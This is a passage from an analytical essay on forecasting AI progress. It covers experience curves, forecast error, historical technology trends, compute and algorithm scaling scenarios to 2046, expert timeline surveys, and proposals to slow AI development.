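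The two laws did almost equally well because production of nearly every technology was growing exponentially. If output doubles at regular intervals, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found little difference between the laws across 51 products and technologies. Their test of Wright's law used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

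The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law matters once production stops accelerating. Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and cumulative output has been doubling every two years. Ten more doublings over twenty years would cut the cost by 89%. If factories instead kept making the same number of units each year, cumulative output would double fewer than three times in those twenty years, and Wright's law would predict a fall of only 46%, while Moore's law would still predict 89%.

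Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present rates of growth, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. That slowdown will test whether the cost of solar power falls with time, as in Moore's law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. If spending on AI chips levels off, Wright's law predicts that their price will fall more slowly too.

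### How quickly forecasts become unreliable

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's-law forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by an average amount, the drift, plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

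E[(error/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The term τ represents future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m represents error in the estimated drift, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it extends. The fraction in front allows for error in K and is the same at every horizon.

Six years of prices contain five yearly changes, so m is 5. For a two-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 2 + 4/5, or 2.8. For a twenty-year forecast, it is 20 + 400/5, or 100. The expected squared error is therefore about 36 times as large for the twenty-year forecast, and the typical error is about six times as large.

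The table applies this to a technology like solar modules, with a drift of 10% a year and a known shock size of 0.15. Prices are percentages of today's price, and the range should contain about two thirds of outcomes.

| Past yearly changes | Years ahead | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 82% | 64–105% |
| 5 | 20 | 14% | 3–61% |
| 33 | 2 | 82% | 66–102% |
| 33 | 20 | 14% | 6–32% |

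A longer record barely narrows the range of the two-year forecast but greatly narrows that of the twenty-year one. Real ranges should be wider than these, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the formula predicts, and they extended the formula to allow for this. The extended version matched the errors of more than 6,000 test forecasts. At horizons beyond eleven years, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to check.

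Fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast because their yearly shocks are larger. The 600-fold fall in token prices that Du reports took less than five years, so prices fell about fourfold a year, faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved. If their relation between speed and shock size holds at this rate, a two-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 6, and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of about 40,000. The twenty-year figure extrapolates the relation well beyond their data, but a forecast with an error anywhere near that large is useless for planning.

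### Trends that lasted

Many technologies improve exponentially, but few do so quickly. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, only five became cheaper by more than 12% a year. Four were computer or electronic hardware, and the fifth was DNA sequencing. The table lists four of these five and solar modules, with total falls in cost calculated from the average annual rates.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Total fall |
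|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | about 100 million-fold |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | about 10 million-fold |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | about 60,000-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | about 24,000-fold |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | about 27-fold |

Transistors are the best precedent for a long, fast exponential. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's B200 had 208 billion in 2024, which is a doubling every two years for more than half a century. Most of the increase came from smaller, more densely packed transistors, and the rest from larger chips. Each reduction in size also made transistors cheaper and, for decades, faster.

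Solar module prices fell more slowly. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Prices stopped falling for several years in the 2000s, when materials became more expensive, and then fell again. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster but much less regularly, with yearly deviations from the trend almost as large as the average improvement. Much of the decline came after 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

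Smooth averages can hide sudden jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to track the best electronic components on sale. They studied 29 capabilities in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted a rise of at least 26% as a substantial advance. In 78% of cases, the advance was over within a year. That first year accounted for 79% of the improvement over three years, compared with a third if progress had been steady. The share is higher because each three-year window starts with a jump, but the pattern still suggests that one or two flat or steep years in AI may not mean the long-term trend has ended or accelerated.

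### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose from 5 megahertz in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004. That is a 760-fold increase, or about 29% a year. At that rate, processors would have reached more than 500 gigahertz by 2024. The fastest desktop chips that year reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

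Heat ended the exponential rise in processor clock speeds. Smaller transistors had previously run at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock speed without making each square millimetre of chip much hotter. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Moore's law for transistors continued, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, but a program that had to do its steps in order no longer got much faster. This limit has mattered less for neural networks, because developers can divide their arithmetic among thousands of processors.

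Airliners, by contrast, stopped getting faster because few airlines wanted supersonic jets, even though engineers could build them. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. At the same growth rate, cruising speed would have reached roughly 2,050 in 1976, the year Concorde began carrying passengers at about 2,150. But Concorde used far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. After Concorde retired in 2003, the remaining airliners flew at about the speed of the 707.

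*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the rise in the airspeed record for military aircraft to a series of engine types, each replacing one that had reached its limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type.

A trend can also slow when one part of a cost does not fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar has no such floor in their forecast, because its modules and its other building costs have both fallen by 12% a year. For AI, the part that does not fall could be electricity, buildings or the time people spend checking results. If half of a service's cost falls 12% a year and the other half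 stays fixed, the total falls by only 46% in twenty years.

Some trends reverse. Farmer and Lafond note that coal power stations became cheaper to build until about 1980 and then more expensive. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled over the period they show, while experts kept forecasting about a third of the actual cost.

### The compute trend of 2012 to 2018

Machine learning has already had one exponential trend that its developers could not sustain. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

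Better chips explained part of the increase, but most of it came from spending more money to run more chips at once. That was easy at first because AlexNet had needed only two graphics cards for less than a week. By 2018 the largest runs used hardware worth millions of dollars. OpenAI expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

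In *AI and Compute*, a report from the Washington research centre CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what continuing the trend would cost at the cloud prices of the time.

| Date | Cost of the largest training run on the 3.4-month trend | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
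| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The entire output of the United States |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027. Chip supply set an even earlier limit, since by the end of 2025 a single training run would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Developers also had to divide each model among more and more processors, which then spent longer exchanging results. A single copy of one 2021 model occupied 280 chips.

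The slowdown had already begun, as Lohn and Musser thought it might have. GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its date. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found slower growth at the start of the 2020s and suggested that demand for the largest models was weakening. That explanation now looks weak, given the roughly fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Including AlphaGo Zero also makes the slowdown look sharper.

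Even so, the two rates led to very different amounts of computation. Extended to the end of 2026, the 3.4-month trend would imply a training run of about 2 × 10³¹ operations. That is 100 times the size of the run that Epoch AI's researchers thought feasible by 2030, and at least 200,000 times that of most of Anthropic's 2026 runs.

Growth in capability did not slow when growth in compute did. Garfinkel had warned in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's figures could support a pessimistic reading instead of the usual optimistic one. If progress had required such a huge increase in compute, each increase had produced less progress than people thought, and progress should slow when growth in compute did. Lohn and Musser doubted that better algorithms and hardware would fully compensate for that slowdown. But measured capability improved faster in 2024, after developers added reasoning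 and large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic now credits algorithms with most of its recent gains. The end of one exponential trend is therefore weak evidence that the whole field is about to slow, as long as developers keep finding other sources of progress.

### How far AI belongs with these technologies

The historical records are better evidence about whether machine learning will become a commodity than about whether it will keep improving exponentially. They track the cost of a fairly constant unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a sequenced genome, and the closest equivalent in AI is the price of a fixed capability. None of them tracks anything like the time horizon, which measures whether models can do work that no earlier model could do at any price.

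These studies also favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, so they could not include a product that failed after three years. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity. The results describe how technologies behave once they have begun to improve steadily, but not how likely a promising technology is to reach that point. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted and found a poor record. In the 1980s, companies eagerly bought AI expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, and then largely abandoned them.

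Modern machine learning has passed this first test, since it has improved quickly for more than a decade and has paying customers. Predicting a change of direction is still difficult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extending a trend assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasts of a plateau have come too early for solar power as well as for oil. Official energy forecasts repeatedly showed solar installation levelling off while it kept growing.

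*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's law for trends whose cause nobody understands: a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that is *a* years old has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of surviving another *t* years. The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula then gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 26% chance of lasting another twenty.

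That figure depends heavily on the starting date. It rises to 41% if the count starts with AlexNet in 2012 and falls to 9% if it starts with the first reasoning models in 2024. The rule also assumes complete ignorance, but forecasters know a good deal about the chips, electricity and money that AI's present growth consumes.

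## What twenty more years would require

At today's growth rates, AI development would soon run short of money and energy. The compute used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Twenty more years at that rate would multiply it by 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, they would provide a factor of only about 2,900, and spending would have to grow about 33-billion-fold to provide the rest.

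If training runs stay the same length, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 divided by 1.49). A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 trillion in a little under six years, and more than the world's yearly output in under ten.

Energy would run short too. A training run of 10²⁶ operations today would grow to 10⁴⁰ operations by 2046. Even with chips 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, the estimated limit for conventional designs, it would use about 2 × 10²⁵ joules, nearly four years' worth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

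Training compute must therefore grow much more slowly for most of the next twenty years. The effect on capability growth depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without ever more computing power.

### How a compute slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect on AI's time horizon with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. As in the earlier formula for research feedback, λ is the return to extra effort and β is the rate at which research gets harder, but here the only effort is E, the compute used for experiments. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so the time horizon's growth rate in this model is proportional to that of compute.

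The result holds only if F is a power law. The researchers checked this by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms but took different amounts of compute to train. Over about four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

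Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the company's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. In the model, this slowdown means AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon would be delayed by seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months before a slowdown and every 14 months after it, a milestone that was one year away at the earlier pace when the slowdown began arrives one year late. One that was five years away arrives five years late. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and AI would reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

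The projected dates already look too late. The researchers assumed that horizons double every seven months, which would have taken GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours around spring 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours by May 2026. The estimated delays could still be about right, because they depend on how closely capability follows compute. Anthropic's small training runs don't settle how close that link is, since the researchers' model also counts compute used for experiments, and Anthropic's total compute has grown quickly.

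The model's larger weakness is that it leaves out researchers, both human and AI. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster.

### Three paths to 2046

The following calculation compares three possible outcomes, all starting at the end of 2026 with a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a time horizon of 16 hours. Training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, when it reaches about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, less than the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI's researchers thought feasible by then. After that, spending grows only as fast as the world economy, at about 3% a year, while chips still improve by 49% a year, so compute grows about 1.5-fold a year.

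Algorithms start by improving 3.5-fold a year, which is Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate, though their range runs from about 2 to 37. The paths differ in what happens next:

- **Compute-bound.** Algorithms slow in proportion to compute after 2030, to about 1.4-fold a year.
- **Algorithm-led.** Algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year until 2046.
- **Feedback.** AI speeds up research from now on, so each tenfold improvement in algorithms takes a fifth less time than the one before. This stops after ten such improvements, in early 2035, and algorithms then improve at the compute-bound rate.

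The table gives effective compute as a multiple of its 2026 level and converts it into a time horizon at the rate measured in the Llama and Qwen models. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Path | Effective compute, 2036 | Time horizon, 2036 | Effective compute, 2046 | Time horizon, 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound | 9 million | 12 working years | 18 billion | 370 working years |
| Algorithm-led | 2 billion | 140 working years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 290,000 working years |
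| Feedback | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 22,000 working years | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 690,000 working years |

The longest horizons are too speculative to take literally, because they extend a slope from two families of older models far beyond any tested task, and no one knows how much harder a ten-year project is for AI than a one-year project. The growth rates are more informative. Until 2030, the time horizon doubles about every six months on the compute-bound and algorithm-led paths. After that, it doubles every eleven months if algorithmic progress keeps its pace and every two years if it slows along with compute growth.

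Even the compute-bound path is a fast exponential by historical standards, since its two-year doubling time matches that of transistor counts under Moore's law. A horizon of 370 working years would be a project that takes a hundred people nearly four years. If AI's horizon were a hundred times shorter on ordinary work than on tests, it would still be more than three and a half working years.

On the feedback path, effective compute in 2046 depends almost entirely on when the acceleration stops. If it never stopped, the formula would give infinite effective compute in early 2036. If it stopped after five tenfold improvements instead of ten, effective compute in 2046 would be thousands of times lower than on the algorithm-led path. A few years of explosive progress could therefore leave AI less capable in 2046 than twenty years of steady improvement would.

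### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates than these paths might suggest, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, assuming nothing disrupted science. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But the 2023 forecast didn't reach a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116.

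AI Impacts defines both milestones as machines doing the work better and more cheaply than human workers, but one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, a 69-year gap between the answers is hard to justify. It suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when either would happen.

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100.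 If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel's short-range forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

AI solved a famous mathematics problem decades earlier than researchers had forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, was about 2054. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future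 of Mathematics with AI*, also list the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that mathematicians have since resolved with AI's help.

Todd made similar mistakes. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

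Some forecasters did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on an exercise in which the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Half of the participants expected human-level AI by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Their success on benchmarks is only modest evidence for their longer forecasts, because predicting one year ahead mostly requires extending a recent trend.

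### How one group's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and revises them often. Several of its members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

| Date | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one did |
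| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier after new models continued the faster time-horizon trend. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

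The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

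The group reached similar dates in several ways. Even if AI's research judgement only keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. In the runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because several of the methods use the same data from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check METR's most important evidence. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. There is also reason for some caution about the group's own dates, because *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's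 pace, and later revised this to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but much closer than most forecasts.

### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave one of the most careful arguments for slower change. In the discussion *AI Timelines*, his median estimate for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. By April 2025, when *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* came out, he had shortened his median for full automation of remote work to about 20 years.

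Erdil measures progress by revenue because no benchmark shows how much of the economy AI can automate. He estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from jobs they could do from home, including about $7.4 trillion in the United States. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, he found, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But its annualized revenue had been growing linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

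He chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

AI revenue has not yet slowed that sharply. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year, which would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion. If the next doubling takes four months, as the last did, and the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, revenue reaches $20 trillion in about eleven years. If the next doubling takes six months, with the same slowdown, revenue reaches it in about sixteen. Erdil's method therefore still predicts a wait of more than a decade, even from today's much higher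 revenue.

Erdil's second argument concerns inference. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as human brains to do the same remote work. He calculated that if chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate, $10 trillion a year could buy 10²⁶ operations a second after twenty years, about ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. But AI may not need to match the brain's raw computation, and Erdil accepts that developers can train a model once and run many copies.

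Erdil also doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development without more chips and data. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would be ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. METR's estimate for Anthropic is far below a tenfold acceleration, but it shows AI speeding up its own development more than Erdil expected before AI had automated much of the economy. His argument is better evidence that broad automation will take a long time than that AI's abilities will improve slowly.

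### Deliberate limits on the pace

All these forecasts could fail because people choose to slow AI down, and past growth is little help in predicting whether they will. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly failed.

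*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace of AI development at the World Economic Forum in 2026, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier" (cited in *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

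These statements are not binding, and Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss are only a proposal. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

The rules already in force do much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable their models can become or how quickly. Companies can also hold back a model themselves. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers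 intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new flagship model.

Public opinion would support stronger measures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, while only 8% think development is too slow. But President Donald Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

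A short pause would change a twenty-year forecast very little. If all research stopped for two years and then resumed at its old pace, the world would reach the 2044 level of capability in 2046. On the compute-bound path, the time horizon would have doubled one fewer time by then.

Research would probably continue during a pause in training or releasing stronger models. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would accumulate better algorithms without using them, then catch up quickly once the pause ended. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, two years of stored improvements would be equivalent to about 12 times as much compute. Others might also steal those improvements and use them sooner. If the limit applied only to training compute, developers could use the better algorithms immediately, and after two years they would get about 12 times as much from the same permitted run.

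To end exponential improvement, governments would have to restrict either capability itself or both compute and algorithms. They would have to keep these limits in place for years in every country able to build leading models. AI could still become a commodity under such limits, because companies could make the permitted models cheaper and easier to use.
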